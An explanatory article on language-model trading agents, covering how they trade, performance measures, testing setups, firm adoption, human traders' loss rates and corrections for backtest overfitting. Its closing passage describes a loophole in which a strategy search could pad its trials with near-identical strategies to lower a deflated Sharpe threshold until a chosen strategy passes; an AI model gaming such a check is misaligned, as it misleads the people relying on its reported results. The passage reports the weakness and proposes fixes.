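# Autonomous financial trading as a test of AI agents' competence and hidden risk

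## What is a trading agent, and how is its performance measured?

A trading agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly reads market information and decides what to buy or sell. Ordinary software collects prices and news, passes them to the model as text, and sends its orders to a broker, an exchange or a simulator. Complete systems of this kind began to appear around 2022. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of the field up to September 2026, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) counted 80 studies that let a system issue trades and measured the results. By 2026, members of the public were also giving such agents real money to trade.

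Trading appeals to people who evaluate AI systems because they can calculate the profit or loss from each decision using market prices, instead of grading answers by hand. Live trading also tests agents on prices that don't exist yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data, as they may be with an exam-style test. However, prices move for many reasons unrelated to the agent, so a good result may owe more to luck than to skill.

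### One decision from start to finish

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a full decision cycle. Its agents start with $100,000 and trade shares of 56 large US companies in a backtest, which replays past market data and records what a strategy would have earned.

The agent makes its trading decisions after the close of every fifth trading day. The program first builds a prompt that describes the state of the market (whether the S&P 500 index is trending up and how many sectors are rising), then lists the account's cash and positions, with the gain or loss on each position. For each of the 56 stocks, the prompt then gives recent returns, trading volume, distance from the year's high and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours.

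The model replies with a list of orders in JSON, a text format that software can read. It can buy a stock up to some share of the account, sell part of a holding, or leave the list empty to make no trades. It may hold at most ten stocks and may not borrow. If the reply is unreadable, the program leaves the portfolio unchanged. Only 4 of 4,394 steps produced no usable reply, all of them with the smallest model.

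Suppose the model orders $10,000 of a stock that closed at $200, and the stock opens the next morning at $202. The simulator fills the order at the open, so the agent pays $202 and misses the overnight rise. The agent also pays a trading cost of 5 basis points (bp, hundredths of a percentage point) plus a tenth of the overnight gap, which is another 10 bp here, for a total of $15. The simulator adds a further charge for the order's effect on the price, which grows with the square root of the order's share of the day's trading. For a stock that trades $1 billion a day and typically moves 1.5%, a $10,000 order adds about half a basis point. An order for 1% of the day's volume, the most that Wang allows, would add about 15 bp.

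If the stock is 3% above its opening price a week later, the position has gained $300 before costs. The next prompt includes that gain along with new prices and news, and the cycle repeats.

Agents that the public uses run the same cycle with different components. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that its authors' own laboratory built. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, each agent woke about every five minutes and could buy, sell or observe. Its successor, DXAP, wakes agents at intervals of 15 minutes to four hours and gives them ten tools. In both systems, users set five sliders, such as risk tolerance and trade size, and write a strategy in their own words.

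The prompts, settings, displayed data, tools and order rules around the model make up the operating layer. It can shape trades in ways that no one intended. DXAP showed its agents a short list of price movers that included the day's top three gainers. Agents opened positions in the third-ranked gainer 290 times and in the fourth-ranked, which the list left out, 160 times, although markets on either side of the cutoff looked otherwise similar. A trading result therefore reflects the model and its operating layer together, which a ranking of "models" by profit can easily hide.

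### Older kinds of automated trader

Computer programs traded long before language models did. A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a person wrote, such as buying when the average price over the last 50 days rises above the average over the last 200 and selling when it drops below. Anyone with the code can read the rule, and the same data always produce the same order.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to trade by trial and error instead of following a written rule. It trades repeatedly in a replayed or simulated market, receives a numerical reward such as its profit, and adjusts its internal parameters to favour the actions that brought more reward. The trained program can usually only turn numbers into orders, and nobody can work out its strategy by reading its parameters.

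A language-model agent usually learns general abilities from text and receives the task of trading in its prompt. It can use a headline about a fraud investigation even if nobody has written a rule for such news, and it can attach a written reason to its order. The distinction from reinforcement-learning agents is not sharp, though, because developers now also tune language models directly on trading rewards, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

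Ren and colleagues also explain why the difference matters to a firm that is accountable for its trades. Existing oversight of trading algorithms assumes that someone can inspect the logic, that the firm's own books record everything the system carries over from one day to the next, and that an approved version produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Language-model agents break all three assumptions. Their logic isn't written down anywhere, and some keep their own memory, which influences later orders.

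A model's trading choices can vary widely when it is given the same scenario again. Barton and colleagues gave models the same market scenario three times, using a moderate randomness setting and removing the option to do nothing. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, changed what it traded, or in which direction, in 35% of 280 test cases. Two Qwen models from Alibaba did so in 90% to 95% of cases. The changed choices earned neither more nor less than the original ones, so this is evidence of inconsistency rather than bad trading.

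Some systems combine the older rule-based approach with a language model. In the personal trading agent in *AllPath* (2026), a fixed rules engine watches positions, while a language model talks to the owner and proposes changes to the strategy each night. For each rule, the owner decides whether the program may only notify them, queue an order for approval, or execute the order itself within risk caps. The same program can therefore give advice on one holding and trade another independently.

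### The basic measures

Suppose an account holds $10,000, half in cash that earns no interest and half in a fund that tracks the stock market. If the market rises 12% over a year, the fund gains $600 and the account returns 6%, with no skill involved.

The results of Wang's agents were close to this example. In the test period from January to November 2026, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1%. The agents kept 57% of their money in stocks on an average day, and 57% of 12.1% is 6.9%. Four of the six models averaged between 6.3% and 8.1%, and the other two earned less. The same caution looked like skill in the falling market of 2022, when the fund lost 18.6% and all six models lost less because they kept less of their money in stocks.

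A return therefore has to be compared with a benchmark, a simple alternative investment, and the choice of benchmark can change whether the agent appears to have done well. In one run over 2020, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 25.4%, while the S&P 500 fund earned 17.2%. But equal investments in all 56 stocks the model could choose from would have earned 40.1%, because Wang's list consists of companies that are large today, so most of them had done well.

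Factor exposure is the part of a portfolio that moves with the whole market or with a style, such as growth stocks or momentum (stocks that have recently risen). Exposure to the market goes by the name beta. The half-invested account has a beta of 0.5, because it moves half as much as the market. Alpha is the return left over once the return explained by factor exposures has been taken out. With the market as the only factor:

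alpha = (agent's return − cash rate) − beta × (market return − cash rate)

If the agent picks its own stocks for the invested half, and they rise 14% instead of 12%, the account makes 7%. If those stocks are as sensitive to the market as the fund was, market exposure explains 6 points and alpha is 1 point. But if they are all growth stocks, in a year when growth stocks in general returned 14%, the extra point comes from the growth style and alpha is zero again. Wang estimates the exposures from daily returns with four factors: the market, company size, growth and momentum.

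The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk by dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of that return, or how widely it varies. If the market's return above the risk-free rate is 12% a year and its volatility is 16%, its Sharpe ratio is 12 / 16 = 0.75. Holding half the account in cash halves both numbers and leaves the ratio at 0.75, so an agent cannot change its ratio just by holding cash. The stock-picking account, with 7% return and 8% volatility, scores about 0.88. The ratio does not show whether a return came from alpha or from an investment style that happened to do well.

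Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in an account's value from a peak to a later low. If an account starts the year at $10,000, rises to $10,800, falls to $9,720 and finishes at $10,700, its return is 7% and its maximum drawdown is 10%. Two accounts with the same return can have very different drawdowns, and an owner who panics and sells at the low doesn't earn the 7%.

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. A trader who puts up $2,000 to back a $10,000 position has a leverage of 5×. If the price rises 12%, the trader gains $1,200, or 60% of the money put up, and if it falls 12%, the trader loses the same amount. A 20% fall would wipe out the $2,000, but the exchange forces the position closed before then, which is called liquidation. For example, if the exchange requires the trader's remaining money to be at least 5% of the position's value, it liquidates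 the position after a fall of about 16%. The trader keeps roughly $420, before fees, and does not benefit if the price later recovers.

The agents on DXAP, most of which traded with simulated money, chose a median leverage of 5×. Only 205 of the 6,400 positions that Barton and colleagues examined ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the gross loss. An average return over a few quiet weeks could show none of this risk.

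### Backtest, paper trading and real money

A backtest costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it with a different model or prompt. Its weak point is that the trades are simulated, so the tester has to assume the price and cost of each one, and many published studies are vague about both. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues examined, 47 reported explicit transaction costs, and 47 reported how orders turned into trades. Information from the future can also leak into a backtest, for instance when the model's training data covers the test period.

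Paper trading means trading at live prices with simulated money. Future data cannot leak into the test because it does not exist yet, but the fills are still simulated. DXAP's paper accounts traded perpetuals, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. The simulator filled every order at the current price with no slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the one they get. It liquidated positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid, the real exchange whose prices it used. Both simplifications tend to make the agents' results look better. The simulator also left out funding, the regular payments between holders of opposite positions, which could have raised or lowered an agent's returns depending on the side it took.

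Agents that trade real money pay actual trading costs. DX Terminal Pro charged a deliberately harsh fee of 2.3% per swap, so a token had to rise about 4.8% before buying and selling it broke even. Real-money tests can't be repeated under the same market conditions, so a model released next year can never trade this year's days. Small trades also provide little evidence of how large orders would move the price, and the real-money positions on DXAP ranged from $14 to $2,000.

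Chance affects results in all three settings, sometimes through seemingly trivial details. Barton and colleagues ran pairs of otherwise identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. One pair finished at −$88 and +$21, and another at +$17 and −$38.

### How far firms use agents

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. It covers banks, insurers and investment firms, so the figures describe financial services in general rather than trading. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 completed the full survey, including the questions on agents. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy.

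| What the firm lets agents do | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that humans make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of 105 is about two firms. The most common agents helped with office work and coding. No more than 9% of respondents used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to within 12 months. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but other evidence is consistent with the survey. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. In *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026),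 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) relayed a Financial Times report that named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, though it wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

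Private users have been less cautious. On DX Terminal Pro, they deposited 4,984 ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts, or about 1.4 ether per account. Their agents spent three weeks trading it for memecoins, tokens whose value comes mostly from jokes and online attention.

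## How often do human traders lose money, and why?

Human traders' results are a natural benchmark for trading agents, because people who give an agent their money could have traded it themselves. Most human traders do badly, although studies differ in which traders they include and how they define a loss.

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) follows US households that bought and sold shares through a discount broker. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) examines day traders in Taiwan, who buy and sell the same share on the same day. *Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2019) tracks people in Brazil who day traded stock index futures, which are agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Individuals in India trade both futures and options on a huge scale. An option gives its buyer the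 right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at a set price, in return for a fee called the premium. India's market regulator, SEBI, publishes these traders' results, most recently in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026). The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, published loss rates in 2018 for contracts for difference (CFDs), which pay the change in an asset's price to traders who never own the asset.

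| Study | Population | What counts as a loss | Result | High earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barber and Odean | 66,465 US households, 1991–1996 | A return below the market's | The average household trailed by 1.5 points a year, the most active fifth by 6.5 | – |
| Barber and colleagues | Taiwanese day traders above a minimum volume, about 277,000 a year, 1992–2006 | A negative abnormal return for the year, after fees | About 80% lost | Under 1% of all day traders profited reliably |
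| Chague and colleagues | Brazilians who began in 2013–2015 and day traded for more than 300 days | A net loss over the whole time | 97% lost | 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage |
| Patankar and Rath | 7.86 million Indian individuals at 15 large brokers, April 2025 to March 2026 | A loss on closed positions over the year, after costs | 87.7% lost | 1.1% made over ₹100,000 (roughly $1,000) in two years |
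| ESMA | Retail CFD accounts in several EU countries | The account lost money | 74–89% lost, on average €1,600 to €29,000 | – |

The US households' results look the least bad because the early 1990s were a good time to own shares. Even the most active fifth earned 11.4% a year, but the market returned 17.9%. Over six years, $10,000 would grow to about $19,100 at the first rate and $26,900 at the second. The average household seems to have done almost as well as the market, but it favoured small companies and cheap "value" shares. After an adjustment for that tilt, the average household trailed by 3.7 percentage points a year and the most active fifth by 10.3, according to LeCompte's *The Lure of Trading?*. The tilt had hidden bad trading, much as idle cash made the results of Wang's agents look better in 2022.

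Only the Brazilian study compares profits with a wage. BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job* reports 1,551 persistent traders, so the 1.1% who beat the minimum wage were about 17 people, about eight of whom earned more than a bank teller. In an earlier version of the paper, Chague and colleagues report that the top trader made $310 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, the standard error of that average is about $148, so the average is 2.1 standard errors above zero. Roughly one in 55 traders with no edge and no costs would do that well by luck, so even the best of the 1,551 may not have been skilled.

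### The arithmetic of active trading

Active investors as a group would trail the market even if they made no mistakes, because of their costs. Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, divides investors into passive ones, who hold every share in proportion to its market value, and active ones, who are everyone else. Suppose a market's shares are worth $100 billion and passive investors own $40 billion of them. If the market rises 10%, shareholders gain $10 billion. The passive investors receive $4 billion, which leaves $6 billion for the active ones, also a gain of 10%. One active investor can beat the market only if another falls behind. If active investors pay 1% in costs, they earn 9% on average.

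Costs add up quickly for people who trade often. Suppose a trader puts the whole account into each trade and pays 0.1% of its value to buy and another 0.1% to sell. One round trip (a purchase and the later sale) leaves 0.999 × 0.999 of the capital. After 100 round trips in a year, 0.999²⁰⁰ remains, or 81.9%, so costs take about 18% of the capital. The trader needs trading gains of 22% to break even. The average US household replaced three-quarters of its portfolio each year, which would cost only 0.15% of the portfolio at the same rates.

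Day traders in Taiwan faced higher charges, with a 0.3% tax on every sale and commissions of at least about 0.05% per side. At those rates, 100 round trips use up a third of the capital.

Sharpe's argument, however, describes the average dollar, so it doesn't show how many people lose money. It also groups together everyone who isn't passive, which may include both professionals and the amateurs who lose money to them. *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) adds that the market changes as companies issue and buy back shares and indexes add and drop companies, so even passive investors have to trade to keep matching it. If they buy at higher prices than active investors paid, active investors as a group can earn more than passive ones before costs. Pedersen, a principal at the investment firm AQR, expects this gain to be modest and says that only data can show whether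 it covers active managers' fees.

For futures and options, the benchmark is instead zero profit before costs, because one side's gain on each contract is the other side's loss. Over two years, individual Indian traders lost ₹1.70 trillion before costs, and the other kinds of trader gained the same amount. More than half of that went to proprietary firms, which trade with their own money.

Among these firms and foreign funds, those that used algorithms for at least one order a year made nearly all of the profits. But individuals whose accounts were flagged as algorithmic lost about ₹517 billion before costs, although that group includes people whose brokers had automatically closed their positions at the end of the day.

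The share of losses due to costs rather than bad trades varies by market. Barber and colleagues note that costs explain most of the losses at the US broker. In India, 82.1% of individuals lost money before costs in the year to March 2026, and costs raised the share to 87.7%. Costs made up about ₹250 billion of the total net loss of ₹917 billion.

### Why people make losing trades

Barber and Odean suggest that overconfidence can explain both the heavy trading and the poor returns. Traders who overrate their information will expect to profit from trades whose real expected gain is smaller than the cost. This is plausible, but brokerage records don't show what traders believed, and other motives could produce the same pattern. In NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), Rachana Baid, dean of India's National Institute of Securities Markets, compares a cheap option to a lottery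 ticket, with a small known cost and a slim chance of a big win. In a SEBI sample, 93% of traders only ever bought options, and about 90% of option buyers lost money, but buyers who enjoy that kind of bet may have known the odds.

People also tend to sell their winners and keep their losers, perhaps because a loss doesn't feel final until they sell. According to Investment Executive, Barber and Odean found this habit even after excluding trades likely made for other reasons, such as tax, a need for cash or rebalancing. The habit costs them money if the winners they sell go on to do better than the losers they keep. On average, the shares that individuals sold later earned more than the ones they bought.

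Baid sees the same habit in India, where the median loss in a losing quarter was ₹10,525 and the median gain in a winning quarter was ₹4,366. This evidence is weaker because a quarterly total can't show whether a trader held on to one bad position or made fifty separate bad trades.

Nobody can examine thousands of shares, so people often buy ones that caught their attention by being in the news or moving sharply, and the prices of those shares may already reflect the excitement. Attention matters less when people sell, because they mostly choose among the few shares they own. It is unclear how much of the total loss this explains. DXAP's agents similarly tended to favor markets on a displayed list of top gainers.

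Leverage makes all of these mistakes more expensive. A trader pays costs on the whole position, so with 5× leverage the 100 round trips above would consume about 63% of the trader's own money instead of 18%. Leverage also means that a smaller price move can trigger liquidation. The Irish Times' *Europe restricts leverage on CFDs to protect retail investors* describes ESMA's leverage limits, which range from 30:1 for major currency pairs down to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. Providers must close positions when the money backing them falls to half the required minimum. At 30:1, a trader who put up only the minimum reaches that point after the price moves about 1.7% against them.

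Options about to expire have a similar effect, because a small move in the index can multiply their price or leave them worthless. In the year to March 2026, 59% of India's trading in index options took place on the day the contracts expired. Baid reports that the median option buyer lost 114% of the capital employed. TradingQnA's *Win Rate, Capital, Experience* explains that the figure can exceed 100% because SEBI used peak margin, the most collateral a trader had posted at any one time, as a stand-in for capital. A trader who kept topping up the account could lose more than the peak margin.

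### Why loss rates are hard to compare

Patankar and Rath list loss rates from several countries, from about 67% for US day traders to the 97% in Brazil, and warn against comparing them directly. Loss rates also vary by product within a country. In India, about 66% of futures traders lost money, compared with 87.7% of options traders.

Hedging can't explain most of the Indian losses. Some people buy options as insurance for shares they own and expect to lose the premium in most years, but over a third of the traders held no shares or share funds at the end of the two years, and traders with less than ₹100,000 in these holdings accounted for 70% of the losses.

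The share of traders who lose money also depends on how long they trade. LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?* reports that 19,646 Brazilians started day trading, so the 97% loss rate describes only the 8% who kept going for more than 300 days. About 30% of those who traded for a single day made a profit, according to Finance Magnates. Much of this gap could come from time alone, rather than from people getting worse with practice. If traders' ability stayed the same and their average daily loss were a tenth of the standard deviation of their daily results, about 46% would be ahead after one day and only 4% after 300 days.

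SEBI's companion study of trading behaviour shows a similar pattern. Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose* reports that 91% of first-year traders lost money, compared with 96.5% of those in their fourth consecutive year. But Patankar and Rath compared new and returning traders within a single year and found almost identical loss rates, 87.8% and 87.7%. Neither result suggests that traders improve with practice.

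People who quit can also distort the figures. In any quarter, 28% to 40% of India's active traders didn't trade in the next one, and 86% to 89% of those who stopped had just lost money, according to TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), which reprints SEBI's press release. A survey of current traders would miss these people. India's overall loss rate fell from 90.9% to 87.7% in the latest year, but the number of traders also fell by 20%, so the rate may have fallen because losing traders left rather than because people traded better. A loss rate for a group of AI agents means little without the rate for human traders on the same exchange over the same weeks.

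### The skilled minority

About one in five of Taiwan's more active day traders made money in a typical year, and many were surely just lucky. To separate luck from skill, Barber and colleagues grouped day traders by their returns in one year and measured how each group did the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, the top group would have done no better than average in the second year.

The 500 traders with the best past records went on to earn abnormal returns, a measure similar to alpha, of 61 basis points (bp) a day before costs and 38 bp after them. Even at the highest legal commission, they made 24 bp a day. Traders with a history of losses went on to lose 29 bp a day after costs. Only about 4,000 people a year, less than 1% of all day traders, had a past record good enough to predict a profit after costs.

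The successful traders concentrated on a few shares. They did best in shares that are hard to value and around company earnings announcements, which suggests that they had better information or reacted to news faster. Nearly two-thirds of their trades came from aggressive orders, so they weren't mainly profiting by waiting for impatient traders to accept their prices.

Traders' results persist over time in India too. Outlook Money reports that traders who had made more than ₹1 million over three years had a 48% chance of making a profit in the next two, compared with 4.7% for those who had lost that much. Among people who traded in all five years, one in 200 made a profit every year. If everyone had the same one-in-ten chance of a profit each year, regardless of earlier results, only one in 100,000 would do so.

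Some of this consistency may come from the type of trade. People who mainly sold options were the only group in SEBI's behaviour study with a positive median return, but they made up only about 2% of the sample, roughly 100 people. An option seller keeps the premium if the market stays calm, but can lose many times that amount in a sharp move. Several profitable years in a row may only mean that there hasn't been a sharp move yet.

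## Why can a strategy that did well on past data fail afterwards?

A strategy may do well on past data because it exploits something real, or only because it happened to suit the prices of that period. Choosing a strategy because it fitted chance features of past data is called backtest overfitting. It can happen without anyone cheating, because if someone tests enough worthless strategies, the best will look good, just as some of Taiwan's day traders would have had a profitable year by luck alone.

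### The best of many worthless strategies

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year will vary by luck, roughly following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one in six such strategies will therefore score above 1.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best score that a researcher should expect from N independent, worthless strategies over one year:

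expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(eN))

Here γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 10 trials, Z(0.9) is 1.28 and Z(0.963) is 1.79, so the expected best is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57. For 100 trials it is 2.53.

Luck matters less over longer periods. With y years of data, the standard deviation of a worthless strategy's ratio falls to 1/√y, and the expected best score shrinks by the same factor. Bailey and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum backtest length, which is the number of years needed to bring the expected best score down to a chosen level. If that level is 1, the minimum number of years is the square of the expected best score for one year of data.

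| Independent worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over one year | Years needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 10.6 |

If someone tries about 45 strategies on five years of data, the best one would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1 by luck alone. A backtest can still be overfit when fewer strategies are tried.

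An overfit strategy can look sensible. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the entry day, the holding period, the loss that triggered an exit, and whether the rule bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations entered on the 11th business day of each month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that the true ratio was below zero. The formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules, but many of these rules were nearly identical.

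The winner of such a search has an expected future return of zero before trading costs and a negative one after them. The expected return can be negative even before costs if the strategy's cumulative profit tends to drift back to a long-run level, because an unusually good past then makes later losses more likely. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies of this kind and found that those with the best past results tended to do worst later.

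### The deflated Sharpe ratio

One safeguard is to keep some data out of the search and test only the best strategy on them, but this works only once. If a researcher checks ten strategies on the reserved data and reports the best, those data have become part of the search. Researchers also remember how markets moved in the reserved years, and may unintentionally design their strategies around that knowledge.

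Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, instead correct for the search itself, by raising the score that a strategy has to beat. Their calculation needs six inputs:

- the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, SR (per day, if the returns are daily)
- the number of returns, T
- the skewness of the returns, which shows whether extreme gains or extreme losses dominate
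- their kurtosis, which shows how common extreme returns are
- the number of trials, N
- the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those trials, V

The first step is to work out the score that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(eN))]

The second step measures how far the strategy is above that threshold, in standard errors, and converts the answer into a probability with the normal distribution function Φ:

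DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

The usual pass mark is 0.95. A strategy whose true ratio was equal to the threshold would reach it only 5% of the time.

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) applied the deflated Sharpe ratio to a search by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for strategies in US shares using data from 2017 to 2021. After 102 trials, the best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for equal holdings of the shares. The threshold was 1.21. The expected best of 102 draws is 2.54 standard deviations above zero, so the threshold implies that the trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Over five years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√5, or 0.45. The strategy beat the threshold by 0.48, or 1.07 standard errors. This gave it a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86,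 which was too low to pass.

If GPT-4.1 had tried only that one strategy, the threshold would have been zero and the result above 0.999. But the caution was justified, because from 2022 to 2025 the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and returned 4.7% in total, compared with 40.8% for equal holdings of the shares.

N, the number of independent trials, is difficult to estimate because variants of a strategy are often so similar that 100 trials give far fewer chances of a lucky result than 100 independent draws would. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) sorted 2,304 trials into 9 groups of similar strategies, and even with this smaller count the deflated Sharpe ratio was only 0.40. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, estimated that about 100 trials by a language model amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones.

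How trials are counted can decide whether a strategy passes. If GPT-4.1's 102 trials had counted as seven, with the same spread of scores, the threshold would have been about 0.66 and the deflated Sharpe ratio about 0.99, so the strategy would have passed shortly before it stopped working. Counting every trial is safer, but it will reject some good strategies.

A short test can make the threshold almost impossible to reach. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 days of test data and 545 recorded trials, which put the threshold at 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year. Almost any real strategy would miss that threshold, so failing is only weak evidence that a strategy lacks skill.

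### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second correction examines the way a researcher chooses strategies, rather than one strategy's score. If past performance is a useful guide, the winner on one part of the data should also do better than most of its rivals on another part. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, check this as follows:

1. Collect the daily profits and losses of every strategy tried, over the same dates.
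2. Cut the dates into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Pick 8 of the 16 blocks and find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining 8 blocks.
5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of picking 8 blocks out of 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the strategy that did best on one half of the data ranks below the median on the other half. For the monthly trading rules on random prices, it was 55%, about what one would expect if past results had no predictive value. Bailey and colleagues then added a real pattern to random prices by raising returns in the first five days of each month, and the probability dropped to 13%. They suggest rejecting anything above 5%, which would have ruled out this real pattern too.

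The method can mislead because it only compares strategies with one another. If all the strategies are equally good, the one that performs best on one half of the data will often rank low on the other half, even though any of them would have been a fine choice. A mediocre winner also looks dependable if most of the other strategies are terrible. This happened in GPT-4.1's search, where the probability of overfitting was only 1%. The winner still ranked well because most of the strategies lost money, but its own profits had fallen nearly to zero.

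Bailey and colleagues warn against including trials that are bound to fail. When a search uses earlier results to guide later trials, they recommend including only the final result. A language model that revises its strategy after every backtest produces many intermediate versions, so the choice of which to include matters a lot.

Neither correction detects a faulty simulation. Gençay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and a perfect deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

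### How real strategies have done afterwards

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 strategies written on Quantopian, an online platform for building and testing trading algorithms. Each had at least six months of results from after the backtest period. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

That figure makes backtests look somewhat less useful than they are. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect measure of skill would predict it poorly. Better evidence of overfitting is that the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies whose developers had run more backtests.

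Patterns in share returns found by academic research also tend to weaken on later data. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 characteristics that published papers had linked to future share returns. Portfolios based on them earned 26% less after the original study's data ended, and 58% less after publication. A return of 1% a month would have fallen to 0.74% and then to 0.42%.

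The 26% drop is an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, since markets may also have changed. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who read the papers and traded on them. A strategy based on a real pattern can therefore still fail once other investors discover the pattern and trade on it.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argue that researchers should demand stronger evidence before accepting an effect. Researchers usually divide an average return by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and accept the effect if the result is above 2 or below −2. About 5% of worthless effects pass this test. After cataloguing more than 300 published factors, Harvey, Liu and Zhu recommended raising the threshold to 3. The t-statistic is roughly the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so over ten years this change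 raises the lowest acceptable Sharpe ratio from 0.63 to 0.95.

Gençay notes that at least one agent system for finding investment factors already uses a fixed hurdle of 3. That is too low for a large search, because the best of 1,000 independent, worthless strategies is expected to reach about 3.25.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, dispute the view that most published effects are flukes. They rebuilt 153 factors and found that about 82% held up in US data. The factors also worked in a dataset that covered 93 countries. In their view, the factors shouldn't be judged as 153 independent tests, because they fall into 13 groups of related effects, and evidence for one member of a group supports the others.

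This is compatible with McLean and Pontiff's results, because an effect can be real and still shrink by half. The rebuilt factors' returns also leave out trading costs, which could wipe out much of what remains. The 82% success rate is for published factors, many of which are based on decades of data, and shouldn't be applied to strategies that an agent has just found in five years of prices.

### When a language model does the searching

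Language models make N, the number of trials, much larger because they can both write and test strategies. In Zhang, You and colleagues' *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), models turn 903 written requests into trading code, which a program then backtests. Gençay found that a search through 100 candidates cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 and $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, and each search took between 28 and 80 minutes. At the lower price, $1,000 would pay for about 55,000 trials.

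The model also learns from each backtest before it proposes the next strategy. *EvoQuantLab* (2026) points out that this makes overfitting a particular danger, because later strategies are tailored more and more closely to the same data.

Gençay ran 53 of these searches. In 16, the model looked for the best raw score, and every search ended with a strategy to report. In the other 37, the program accepted a strategy only if it beat a deflated threshold, which it updated after every trial, and only one search found a strategy that passed. On later data, the confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio of every selected strategy, including that one, contained zero.

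These results don't prove that the strategies were worthless. It takes about 11 years of data to clearly distinguish a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from zero, and Gençay's later periods lasted only four years for shares and nine for exchange-traded funds. But someone who ran one of the 16 uncorrected searches would have received a recommendation with no sign of how weak the evidence was.

Putting the threshold inside the search also creates a loophole. The threshold depends on the number of trials and the spread of their scores. At 100 trials, adding one more average strategy reduces the spread by about 0.5% but raises the trial-count factor by only 0.1%, so the threshold falls. A program could add near-identical strategies with average scores until a chosen strategy passed. Gençay reproduced the effect with scripted trials, and proposes either setting a minimum spread or never letting the threshold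 fall.

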